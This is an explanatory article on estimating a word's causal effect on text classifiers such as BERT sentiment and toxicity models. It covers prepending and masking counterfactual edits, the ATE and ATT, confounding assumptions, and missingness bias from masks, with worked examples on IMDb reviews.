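# Estimating the causal effect of a word or phrase on a text classifier's output by inserting and masking it

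## What does it mean for a word to cause a classifier's output?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless online comments. To find out how much a word contributes to the classifier's output, researchers use methods from causal inference, the part of statistics that separates the effect of an intervention from association. They pair each text with a copy that differs only in whether the word is present, compare the outputs for the two versions, and average the difference over many texts.

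Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, report that IMDb film reviews containing the word "love" are labeled positive 18.4 percentage points more often than those without it. The word may cause some of that gap. But a reviewer who loves a film usually praises the acting and the music as well, and those sentences would earn the review a positive label with or without "love" in it. The word also appears where it isn't praise, as in a negative review that uses it for a character's feelings about a girl. Frees and Pollack put the word's own contribution at 2.9 percentage points. Such a figure is ambiguous, because "contribution" can mean a change in a program's output or a change in the verdict that people would give, and the literature often fails to distinguish the two.

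### Classifiers and their data

A classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them into numbers. It uses these to compute an output, usually the probability that the text belongs to a given category. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label. Most of the classifiers in this literature build on BERT, a language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, or on DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) observe in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that these architectures do not distinguish between causes, effects and confounders, which are factors that influence both the presence of a word and the label.

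Two datasets recur, IMDb and Civil Comments. The IMDb collection, which Stanford distributes, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive and half negative. A review is labelled positive if the reviewer gave a score of 7 or more out of 10 and negative if the score was 4 or less. The collection leaves out reviews with scores in between. Civil Comments contains about 1.8 million comments from a commenting plugin for independent English-language news sites. Each comment has a toxicity score between 0 and 1, based on annotators' judgements, and most scores are 0. To get a yes-or-no label, Frees and Pollack count every comment with a score above 0 as toxic, 540,110 in all, and draw an equal number from the comments that scored 0.

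### Treatment and potential outcomes

In causal inference, the treatment, T, is the factor whose effect one wants to know. Here, T is 1 if the word is present in a text and 0 if it is absent. Everything else in the text is X, and the full text is Z = (X, T). In practice, T is often cruder than the presence of a word. The treated reviews that Frees and Pollack print include "beloved", "thriller-lover" and the film title *Love Actually*, so their treatment is in effect the presence of the string "love".

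For each text there are two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the word present and Y(0) the outcome with it absent, while X stays the same. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over all texts:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The average treatment effect on the treated covers only the texts that contained the word to begin with:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

In an invented example, review A is labeled positive and reads "I love the photography, though the plot drags a little", while review B is labeled negative and reads "A tired script and a bored cast". An edit removes "love" from A or adds it to B. The classifier outputs the probability of a positive verdict for each review before and after its edit.

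| Review | Contains "love" originally | Output with "love" | Output without "love" | Difference | Label with "love" | Label without "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | positive | unknown |
| B | no | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | unknown | negative |

Over these two reviews the ATE on the output is 0.10, the mean of 0.15 and 0.05. The ATT is 0.15, since only A had the word naturally. Someone who merely compared the original texts would find a gap of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. That gap splits exactly into two parts:

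E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = ATT + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

The bracketed term is the difference that would remain if "love" were removed from every review. In the example it is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, because A is the kinder review even without the word. The 18.4 points on IMDb break down in the same way.

We can hold X, the rest of the text, fixed or let it vary with the word. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) calls the effect isolated if the rest of the text follows the same distribution whether or not the word is present. It calls the effect natural if the rest of the text varies as it does in real writing, where texts containing "love" also tend to contain the words that usually appear with it. When texts are randomly assigned to readers, the natural effect is the difference in average label between texts with the word and texts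 without it. Averaging an isolated effect over all texts in a collection gives the average treatment effect (ATE), and averaging it over the contexts in which the word actually occurs gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).

### The effect on a fixed classifier

The right-hand columns of the table have holes in them and the output columns do not. That is the main difference between the two quantities. Let f be a classifier whose training is over. The effect on the classifier is

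E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)]

and anyone with access to f can compute it by running the program on both versions of every text. Causal inference normally has to manage without one of the two potential outcomes, because a patient either took the drug or did not. Feder and colleagues point out that here the predictor is itself the causal system, which makes the situation similar to a randomised experiment.

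Confounding does not bias this quantity. It arises because writers decide where "love" goes, but the person who edits the inputs overrides that decision in every text. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the features of a real object from the values entered into an algorithm. The inputs cause the output, so the calculation requires no other causal knowledge, such as how the features influence one another outside the computer.

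The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues has two yes-or-no features that always agree, each being 1 half of the time, and a program that returns the first and ignores the second. Across natural inputs, the average output is 1 when the second feature is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so comparing natural inputs gives the second feature an effect of 1. Changing the second feature while holding the first fixed leaves the output the same, which correctly gives an effect of 0. Janzing and colleagues work the example in Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among its features. The second feature's Shapley value is plus or minus a quarter when calculated by conditioning on how the features naturally occur together, and 0 when calculated by intervening.

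One objection is that forcing one feature while leaving the others alone can produce inputs that never occur, such as one where the two features in the example disagree. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who hold that intervention can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. In text, for example, nobody would write a negative review with "love" stuck on the front, and a classifier's output on it may be due to the oddity. The measured effect on the classifier is therefore exact only for the particular edit made, and the remaining doubt is about the quality of that edit.

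Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, that the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan default, ranked its features by each method, and reset up to ten features in order of rank for rejected applicants. Following the ranking from interventions lowered the predicted odds of default far more, as one would expect, since that ranking contains only features the model uses. They also took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Conditioning recovered more of the 40, because the model had tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group and conditioning spread the credit back over the group.

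The second method, "true to the data", uses conditioning, which gives credit to anything that correlates with what the model uses. It therefore doesn't measure what a word does to people's labels. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found that it gave weight to body mass index in a mortality model that had never received body mass index as an input. Giving credit to correlated features may help a biologist choose which genes to test. For a single word, though, the method yields a quantity closely related to the 18.4-point gap rather than either of the causal effects.

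### The effect on the label

The effect on the label is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y is now the label that people give. Observing it directly would require showing people the edited reviews and collecting new labels, but studies that estimate such effects at scale use a model in place of people.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, start from an imaginary oracle, g₀(X, t), which returns the expected label for any text with the word set to t. With the oracle, the ATE would be the average of g₀(X, 1) − g₀(X, 0). Without it, one trains an ordinary model g on the labelled texts and substitutes it, which gives the direct estimate:

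direct estimate = (1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)]

This effect is calculated in the same way as the effect on a classifier, with g in place of f. The result is exactly how much the edit changes g's output on the texts in question. It is only as accurate an estimate of what people would do as g's predictions on unlabelled texts, which can be badly wrong even when g does well on ordinary reviews.

Suppose half of all reviews contain both "love" and "wonderful" and the other half contain neither. In the first half, 70% of reviews are positive, compared with 30% in the second, and only "wonderful" influences people's labels. One model predicts 0.3 and adds 0.4 when "love" is present, while another does the same for "wonderful". They agree on every review in the data, so no test on that data could separate them. The direct estimate for "love" is 0.40 with the first model and 0 with the second. Each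 number correctly describes its model, but the true effect of "love" on the label is 0. More generally, Bansal and Sharma explain that training data often leave a model underspecified, so training can return several models of similar accuracy that give different weights to the same features.

Real data are less extreme. Some reviews contain "love" without "wonderful", and with enough of them a sufficiently flexible model would learn which word matters. The correlation between a word and its surroundings is therefore a problem only because it leaves few examples of the unusual combinations, which have little influence on training but a large influence on the estimate. Bansal and Sharma correct the direct estimate with a weighted average of the model's errors, as do Frees and Pollack.

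Keeping the two effects separate also lets us compare them. If removing a word changes a classifier's output by 15 points on average and people's labels by 3, the classifier relies on the word too heavily. Bansal and Sharma want to train classifiers whose response to a word matches its effect on the label, instead of classifiers that ignore the word. Their example is a numerical rating inside a review, such as "8/10". The rating misleads a classifier when the rest of the review is damning, but it is useful evidence when the prose is ambiguous, and a classifier that ignored it would lose accuracy.

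### What the effect on the label requires

Because one potential outcome is always missing, we can estimate the effect on the label from data only by making assumptions. Feder and colleagues set out the three standard ones, which apply to a word in a text as follows.

- Consistency: the label that a text received is the potential outcome for the version that people saw. If T = 1 then Y = Y(1), and if T = 0 then Y = Y(0).
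- No unmeasured confounding: among texts with the same X, the presence of the word is independent of Y(0) and Y(1).
- Overlap: 0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1 for every X, so that any given surroundings could occur with the word or without it.

The derivation takes three steps. For t = 0 or 1, E[Y(t)] is the average over X of E[Y(t) | X]. With no unmeasured confounding, adding the condition T = t changes nothing, so this equals the average over X of E[Y(t) | X, T = t]. By consistency, Y(t) is then just the observed label Y, and overlap guarantees that there are texts from which to compute it. The result contains only observable quantities:

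ATE = E[ E[Y | X, T = 1] − E[Y | X, T = 0] ]

Consistency can fail when the treatment is a word. Feder and colleagues note that it fails when a treatment has several unrecorded versions with different effects, as "love" does. "I love this film", "they fall in love" and *Love Actually* all set T to 1, but only the first is likely to affect a reader's opinion of the film. An isolated "love" at the start of a review is another version, which no labelled review contains.

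Overlap is the least plausible of the three assumptions in long texts. For example, "love" is almost the only word that fits after "the two of them fall in". According to *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), a numerical representation of the text detailed enough to capture every confounder will also predict the treatment perfectly, but a less detailed one will miss some confounders. Frees and Pollack concede that their IMDb data violate the overlap assumption.

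The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is hard to defend in most observational research, but the way people label texts can make it plausible in text research. Lin and colleagues point out that the builders of many datasets assign texts to outside annotators at random. An annotator's politics, mood or strictness is then not systematically related to the words in the text, and the annotator learns about the writer only from the text. Anything that affects both the word's presence and the label must therefore affect the label through the text, and X contains all of the text apart from the word.

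Feder and colleagues are more cautious, and write that even with random assignment we must assume that readers' ideology or tastes do not confound the effect. But if assignment is truly random, these traits can make the effect vary between readers without biasing its average. The more serious problem is that a model works with a compressed representation of the text X, and anything lost in the compression goes uncontrolled. In their example, second-person pronouns might seem to make posts offensive when the real cause is a lack of politeness that the model failed to capture. Lin and colleagues treat the same loss as a failure of consistency, and consider it the hardest of the problems to avoid.

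### Two causal graphs

Researchers record such assumptions in a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second. The graph of Bansal and Sharma begins with C, the writer's hidden intent:

T ← C → X, with T → Y and X → Y

A writer who means to praise a film will tend to use glowing adjectives, which are part of X, the rest of the text, and may add "9/10", which is the treatment. The treatment and X are statistically dependent only because the writer's intent influences both.

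Frees and Pollack find that questionable, on the ground that each word in a text depends on the words before it. "Fall in" makes "love" likely whatever the writer thinks of the film. Their graph has a double-headed arrow, which stands for dependence of any origin:

T ↔ X, with T → Y and X → Y

The writer's intent may still be at work, but it can reach the label only through the text.

The disagreement makes little difference to the estimate. Confounding arises through back-door paths, which are routes from T to Y that start with an arrow pointing into T. The path is T ← C → X → Y in Bansal and Sharma's graph and T ↔ X → Y in Frees and Pollack's. Holding X fixed blocks both paths, so both pairs can use the formula above. If words also shape the words that come after them, part of X is a consequence of T, and holding X fixed excludes any effect that "love" has through the rest of the review.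 That suits the perspective of an annotator, who receives a finished text.

The graphs matter more when the researchers build artificial data to test their methods. Bansal and Sharma train a small classifier to compute a yes-or-no property of each comment, which stands in for the writer's intent and largely determines which comments receive the treatment. Frees and Pollack do not model intent. They add an artificial word to randomly chosen reviews, which removes the dependence between word and context that their graph allows.

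Neither graph has an arrow from C to Y. Frees and Pollack justify the omission by saying that writer and reviewer do not interact directly, which is reasonable for Civil Comments, where other people judge the comment. On IMDb, however, the writer is the reviewer, and the label is the writer's own score. Lin and colleagues do not include IMDb among their example datasets for random assignment. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, separate three ways a sentiment label can arise: a person gives a rating and then writes a review to justify it, a person writes the review first and then considers what rating to give, or an annotator infers the writer's rating from the text. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) adds that for established review datasets such as Yelp and Amazon, researchers cannot go back and ask each user which process they followed.

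If the writer chose the score before writing the review, deleting "love" from the review could not have changed the score, so the word's effect on the score is zero. The adjusted difference could still be positive, because the word carries some information about the writer's opinion that the rest of the review does not fully reveal. An estimate such as 2.9 points therefore makes most sense as a guess at how much the word would sway other readers, using the writers' scores in place of those readers' scores. The writer's hidden opinion probably biases this estimate upwards.

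## How is a counterfactual text built by prepending or masking?

Both effects compare two versions of each text, but a collection of reviews contains only the version somebody wrote. A program has to produce the other version, called the counterfactual text. Frees and Pollack use a rule that requires no knowledge of grammar or meaning. They choose a phrase, search each text for it, and proceed as follows.

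1. If the phrase is absent, the original text is (X, 0). Put the phrase in front of the text to get (X, 1).
2. If the phrase is present, the original text is (X, 1). Replace the phrase with a mask token wherever it occurs to get (X, 0).

The mask token is a placeholder from BERT's original training, which consisted largely of predicting the words hidden behind it. The table below shows the rule applied to reviews A and B from the earlier example, with ■ standing for the mask token. For simplicity, each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

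| Review | With "love", (X, 1) | Without "love", (X, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | i · love · the · photography · , · though · the · plot · drags · a · little (original) | i · ■ · the · photography · , · though · the · plot · drags · a · little (edited) |
| B | love · a · tired · script · and · a · bored · cast (edited) | a · tired · script · and · a · bored · cast (original) |

In review A, the edit changes one of eleven tokens and leaves the other ten in place. In review B, it adds one token at the start, which moves the original seven one place to the right. BERT combines each token with a code for its position, so the shift slightly alters the whole input.

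The new word's meaning in review B depends on how the review opens. "Love a tired script and a bored cast" is nearly a sentence, and a sarcastic reviewer might write it. If the review had begun "The cast looks bored", prepending "love" would have produced "love the cast looks bored", in which "love" has no grammatical role.

### What counts as containing the word

The rule needs a test for whether the word is present, and the choice of test can halve the number of treated texts. Frees and Pollack in effect use a string search, which matches all ten of the randomly chosen treated snippets they print. A search for the whole word "love" would match five, or four if the search is case-sensitive, because one of the five matches is the title *Love Actually*. Accepting other forms of the verb would add "loved".

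Each row of the next table has an invented text whose treatment depends on one such choice. The phrase is "fall in love" in the fourth row and "love" in the others.

| Choice | Text | T = 0 if the test | T = 1 if the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrings | "his beloved dog" | requires a whole word | accepts part of a word |
| Capitals | "better than *Love Actually*" | distinguishes capitals | ignores capitals |
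| Inflections | "I loved the songs" | requires the exact form | accepts any form of the verb |
| Several tokens | "they fall slowly in love" | requires the exact phrase | allows words in between |
| Negation | "I did not love it" | excludes negated uses | includes them |

If the test for whether a text contains the word is too narrow, some texts classed as lacking the word will still contain a form of it. For example, if "I loved this film" counts as untreated, the rule compares it with "love I loved this film", which is a comparison between one expression of love and two. A test that is too broad matches unrelated words. Bansal and Sharma count "killed" and "killing" as instances of "kill" in Civil Comments, which makes sense for toxicity, but a simple search for the letters "kill" would also match "skill" and "painkiller".

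The test should also agree with the edit and the classifier on what counts as an occurrence of the word. If the test accepts substrings but the edit masks only whole words, "beloved" remains in the version without "love". Masking just the four letters leaves the fragments "be" and "d" around the placeholder. Bansal and Sharma use a tokenizer that lowercases all text, so their classifier receives the same token for "Love" and "love". With such a classifier, a case-sensitive test would miss "Love", and the edit would add "love" to an input that already contains it.

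Small differences in a presence test's code can greatly change which texts it matches. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model wrote presence tests as one-line Python expressions, and several of the tests for IMDb handle the same kind of word differently. One splits the review at spaces and looks for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", so it misses "superb" followed by a full stop. Another looks for "brilliant", "incredible" or "amazing" anywhere in the text, so it also accepts "amazingly". A third requires "favorite" or "favorites" together with a negative word such as "no" or "not", but it searches for the negative words as substrings. Since "another" contains both "no" and "not", most long reviews would pass that part of the test.

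Negation is hard to handle even when the programmer anticipates it. One of the tests from Ravuru and Srivastava checks for "bad", "worst" or "terrible" and makes an exception for phrases such as "not bad". The exception applies to the whole review, so "the acting is not bad but the script is terrible" counts as containing none of the three words. A test for "love" with no such exception counts "I did not love it" as a treated text. Masking "love" there removes part of a complaint and may raise the classifier's output, although masking it in other texts would lower the output.

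The program can replace a phrase of several tokens with a single mask or with one mask per token. Replacing "fall in love" with a single mask shortens the text by two tokens. Short search strings can also match unrelated text. Bansal and Sharma look for high ratings in IMDb reviews by searching for "7/", "8/" or "9/", and for low ratings by searching for "2/", "3/" or "4/". But "9/" also occurs in "9/11", and "3/" in "3/4 of the film". They replace high ratings with "Treated" and delete low ones. An untreated review in this dataset therefore had a low rating that they deleted, so it differs from a review whose writer gave no rating.

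T is 1 whether "love" occurs once or five times, but masking has to cover every occurrence. In "love the songs, love the cast", masking only the first "love" would leave a text that still contains the word, so the rule is to mask both. Masking can therefore remove several occurrences, while prepending always adds one.

Bansal and Sharma warn that an error in constructing the counterfactual text can make the estimated effect wrong, so they evaluated their method only on simple tokens.

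### Two comparisons in one average

The rule produces two kinds of pair. A review that already had "love" provides a comparison between the word in its natural place and a mask. A review that lacked it provides a comparison between the word at the front and nothing at all. For a classifier f, let

M = the average of f(original) − f(masked) over texts that contain the phrase

R = the average of f(prepended) − f(original) over texts that do not

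If p is the proportion of texts that contain the phrase, averaging over all pairs gives

ATE = p × M + (1 − p) × R

Suppose a quarter of the reviews contain "love", masking it lowers the output by 0.06 on average, and prepending it to the other reviews raises the output by 0.01. Then the ATE is 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.015 + 0.0075 = 0.0225, which is not the effect of either edit alone. Masking accounts for two thirds of the ATE, although only a quarter of the reviews contain the word.

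The ATE also depends on p. With the same M and R, it would be 0.035 in a collection where half the reviews contained "love". Two collections can therefore yield different effects even if the classifier responds to each edit the same way in both. The test for whether a review contains the word also affects p. Switching from substrings to whole words might halve p from 0.25 to 0.125, which would lower the ATE to about 0.016 if M and R stayed the same.

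For a rare word, nearly all the counterfactual texts are built by prepending. Bansal and Sharma find "kill" in about 3% of Civil Comments, so under the prepend-and-mask rule, 97% of the comments being averaged would have "kill" prepended. To make the word less rare, they discard nine tenths of the comments without it. This alone would raise the share of masked comments from 3% to about 24%, and would change the ATE without any change in the classifier.

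M and R could differ even if both edits were perfect, because they come from different texts. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimated the effects of positive words on the labels of Kindle book reviews. The average effect was 0.547 where the rest of the text had equal numbers of positive and negative words, and 0.239 where positive words outnumbered negative ones by three. Their explanation is that "excellent" adds little to a sentence that already contains "marvelous". Since "love" tends to occur alongside other praise, removing it may have less effect than adding it to a more balanced review.

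Any gap between M and R therefore reflects differences in both the texts and the edits. A researcher could separate the two by applying both edits to the same texts, for example by masking "love" in review A, then prepending "love" to the masked version and recording how each edit changes the output.

Cheng and colleagues also distinguish the probability of necessity from the probability of sufficiency. Masking corresponds to necessity, which is the probability that a positive label on a text containing the word would become negative without it. Prepending corresponds to sufficiency, which is the probability that a negative label on a text lacking the word would become positive with it.

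Let P₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and P₀ the probability without it, for a given rest of the text. Cheng and colleagues assume that a positive word can never turn a positive label into a negative one. In that case P₁ − P₀ is the probability that the label depends on the word, and it follows that

necessity = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

sufficiency = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

If P₁ is 0.80 and P₀ is 0.72, the effect is 8 percentage points whether the word is added or removed. Necessity is 0.10 and sufficiency is about 0.29, so removing the word would turn a tenth of the positive labels negative, while adding it would turn more than a quarter of the negative labels positive. The assumption is reasonable for "excellent", their example, but doubtful for "love", which can follow "not" or describe someone in the plot.

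### Prepending and then masking

Under this rule, prepending a word and then masking it, or the reverse, does not restore the original text. Prepending "love" to review B gives "love a tired script and a bored cast", and masking it then gives "■ a tired script and a bored cast", which has a placeholder that the original lacked. In the other order, masking "love" turns the start of review A into "I ■ the photography", and prepending it then gives "love I ■ the photography", with the word in the wrong place and the mask still there.

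*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) applies three formal requirements from Judea Pearl's theory of causality to models that generate counterfactual images. Effectiveness means that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. In Pearl's theory, reversibility rules out multiple solutions due to feedback loops. For image models, *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) interprets reversibility as going from the original to the counterfactual and back, and measures how far the result is from the original.

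The prepend-and-mask rule satisfies effectiveness, provided the edit removes everything that the test detects. It satisfies composition because it uses the original text for the value of T that the text already has. It fails the round trip because prepending the phrase and then masking it leaves a mask in the text. The effect of this failure is the classifier's output for "■ a tired script and a bored cast" minus its output for the original review B. If the difference is close to zero, the leftover mask is harmless for that text, but whether classifiers react to the mask itself must be tested empirically.

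The problem arises when Frees and Pollack test their method. They put an artificial word such as "asparagus" in front of half the reviews, change some of the labels so that the word has a known effect, and check whether the method recovers it. Masking the word in these treated reviews leaves a mask at the front, so half of the versions without "asparagus" start with a mask and the other half don't.

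The test also has almost no examples of the edit that matters most for "love", which is replacing a word in the middle of a sentence with a mask. Reviewers hardly ever mention asparagus, so nearly every mask in the test data is at the front of the text, while the masks that replace "love" in real reviews are usually mid-sentence. Good results with "asparagus" are therefore only indirect evidence that the method works for mid-sentence masks.

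### Swapping one word for another

Bansal and Sharma avoid the leftover mask in their artificial version of Civil Comments. They put "Treated" in front of every treated comment and "Untreated" in front of every other comment, then make a counterfactual text by swapping one word for the other. Review B would go from "Untreated a tired script and a bored cast" to "Treated a tired script and a bored cast", and a second swap would restore it exactly.

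All pairs now have the same form, so the average no longer mixes two comparisons, although the effect can still vary between texts. The other words also keep their positions, as long as the tokenizer splits "Treated" and "Untreated" into the same number of tokens.

The drawback is that every version contains a treatment word. The swap measures the difference between "Treated" and "Untreated", and the classifier may respond to either. This is harmless when the experimenter controls what the labels depend on, but for a real word it changes which effect is measured. Suppose adding "love" to a text raises the output by 0.03 and adding "hate" lowers it by 0.05. Replacing "hate" with "love" would then raise the output by about 0.08 if the two effects add up, and we could not tell from the result how much of that is due to "love". For their main experiments, Frees and Pollack compared texts with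 and without the word instead of swapping antonyms, but they suggest trying antonyms and neutral words of the same part of speech in future work.

### Deleting instead of masking

Another option is to delete the word and close the gap, which would turn review A into "I the photography, though the plot drags a little". Deletion exactly reverses prepending, so if the program adds "love" to review B and then deletes it, the original returns. Prepending does not reverse deletion, since deleting "love" from review A and then prepending it gives a text that begins "love I the photography".

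Frees and Pollack mask the chosen word to make counterfactual texts, but when they build their artificial data, they delete the word from any untreated review that contains it. This seldom matters for a rare word like "asparagus", but with a common word, some untreated texts would have gaps that the masking rule would never produce.

Deletion shortens the text and moves every later token one place to the left, whereas masking preserves the length but adds a symbol that no reviewer wrote. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses both, along with a third method that works inside the model. BERT processes each token by taking a weighted combination of information from all the tokens, and this method sets the removed word's weight to zero so that none of its information is passed on. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability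 and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), the remaining tokens keep their positions and their weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The method needs no placeholder, but it requires access to the inside of the classifier.

The same work also considers filling the gap with other words. A language model generates replacements that fit the context, such as "like", "hate" and "admire" for "I ■ the photography". The classifier processes each resulting text, and the method averages the predictions, giving more weight to likelier replacements. The texts are fluent, but the method was more than ten times slower than the others. When the aim is to remove one particular word, the program would also have to exclude that word from the replacements. After "the two of them fall in", for example, the language model would mostly generate "love" again.

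These choices are variants of a wider problem, how to simulate the removal of a feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 methods that explain a model this way. Some substitute a neutral value, as masking does, some average over other values, and others train a separate model without the feature. Bansal and Sharma include a baseline close to this last approach, a classifier whose input never contains the treatment word. It can show how much accuracy depends on the word, but not how a classifier that receives the word responds to it.

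### Editing only the texts that contain the word

Frees and Pollack call their own definition of treatment problematic because prepending a word produces texts that would not naturally occur. They consider adding the word at the end, or having a language model insert it, similarly arbitrary. They would prefer to estimate the ATT, the effect on texts that originally contained the word, which would only involve masking or replacing words where their writers had put them.

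This keeps M in the formula above and drops R. The result no longer depends on how many texts lack the word, and every treated version is a real review. Ravuru and Srivastava also edit only texts that already contain the feature, but they use a language model to rewrite the text instead of masking it. They acknowledge that even this kind of edit cannot hold every other property of the text fixed.

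The ATT is the better choice for measuring how much a classifier relies on "love" in the reviews where people use it. It can't be used to predict the effect of adding "love" to a review that lacked it, which is the effect that matters if writers might manipulate the classifier. An artificial insertion may even be realistic for that purpose, since a manipulator could do the same.

The ATT is also harder to validate. The test with "asparagus" relies on assigning the word at random, which is impossible when the writers chose the word. One could mask every natural instance and then prepend a new word at random, but this would bring back the artificial texts the ATT was meant to avoid. Frees and Pollack leave the problem open and say they do not trust their ATT results.

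## Does the classifier respond to the word or to the edit?

Masking "love" in review A removes the word, but it also adds a placeholder where no reviewer would write one. Either could change the classifier's output. Prepending a word has the same problem, because few reviewers open with a stray word.

BERT is first trained on text with many masked words (pre-training), then trained to classify sentiment on reviews that contain no masks (fine-tuning). In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out that a masked sentence is therefore ordinary input for the pre-trained model but not for the fine-tuned one. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples a model learned from.

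Hase and colleagues give an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by masking it. The importance is the output for the word minus the output for a lone mask, which is the same for every word. No fine-tuning example contained a mask, so the output for a lone mask depends largely on the model's random starting values and on technical settings, and two researchers who trained on the same dictionary could get different effects for "love".

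Hase and colleagues concede that, for one trained classifier, replacing the word clearly caused the output to change. They object that people take the result to reflect what the model learned about the word.

### Word effect and edit effect

To separate the two, imagine an ideal version of each edited text, one that differs in the word but reads like an ordinary review. For masking,

f(original) − f(masked) = [f(original) − f(ideal)] + [f(ideal) − f(masked)]

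and for prepending,

f(prepended) − f(original) = [f(ideal) − f(original)] + [f(prepended) − f(ideal)]

In both lines, the first bracket is the word effect and the second is the edit effect. Nobody can compute the brackets exactly, because there is no single ideal version of a review without "love", but the equations show the direction of the error.

Suppose that any oddity, whether a mask or a stray word, lowers the output by d. The masked text comes second in its subtraction, so M, the average change from masking, is too high by d. The prepended text comes first, so R, the average change from prepending, is too low by d. If a proportion p of the texts contain the word, the error in the ATE is

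p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

When p is 1/2, the errors in the two parts of the ATE cancel, so the ATE is correct. When p is 1/4, the ATE is too low by d/2. The ATT uses only M, so it is too high by d. Editing only texts that already contain the word avoids inserting stray words at the front, but the full error from the mask remains in the estimate.

Tests with artificial words are of little use for judging how a classifier responds to the oddity of a prepended word, because in the *CausalSent* experiments the model trains on many reviews that begin with the artificial word. A classifier trained on real reviews has not seen many that begin with a prepended "love".

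### How much masks disturb a classifier

Hase and colleagues measured the disturbance with BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They trained ten copies of each on the datasets SST-2, which has short extracts from film reviews, and SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and recorded the accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy between methods must come from how the tokens were removed.

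The two best ways to remove tokens were replacing them with mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to them. The better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. Deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's score on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Setting the tokens' numerical representations to zero lowered BERT's score by up to 10.5 points more than masking did. On this evidence, masking is one of the least disruptive methods, but a ranking doesn't show how much disruption even the best method causes.

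In a second experiment, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed, under the same label. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports a similar remedy with no loss of performance, although training took roughly twice as long. The paper also tested texts in which every token was a mask. The sensible prediction for such texts is the most common class, and ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always predicting that class.

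Training on masked texts is a good option for someone about to build a classifier. It doesn't help with an existing one, because retraining produces a different model, which may respond differently to "love".

All these experiments remove far more than one word. Results also vary with the length of the text. *ICE* (2026) scored how well explanations pick out the words that matter to a model, using deletion and one other way of removing words. Deletion gave higher scores on SST-2, but the other method gave higher scores for most models on the much longer IMDb reviews. Unnatural text poses a further risk when the classifier is a prompted large language model, because it may cause unwarranted behaviour, such as a refusal to answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

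### Missingness bias

The name for this kind of distortion, missingness bias, comes from research on images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and gave the altered images to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. When half of each photograph was blacked out, the model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. A different type of model, which can drop patches from its input altogether, mostly kept its original predictions. Jain and colleagues remark that words, unlike pixels, are easy to remove from an input, which looks optimistic given the results for RoBERTa.

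Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, apply the idea to text as well. They define the bias as the shift in predicted classes when features disappear at random:

MissingnessBias(f) = D_KL( E[Class(f(x′))] ‖ E[Class(f(x))] )

Here x is an ordinary text and x′ is a copy in which each word has the same chance of removal. Class(f(x)) is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other, so its average is the share of texts that the classifier puts in each class. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. If the share of positive verdicts is q on ordinary texts and q′ after removal, it is

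q′ × ln(q′/q) + (1 − q′) × ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

A classifier that calls half of all reviews positive, but only 30% once words are missing, would have a bias of about 0.08.

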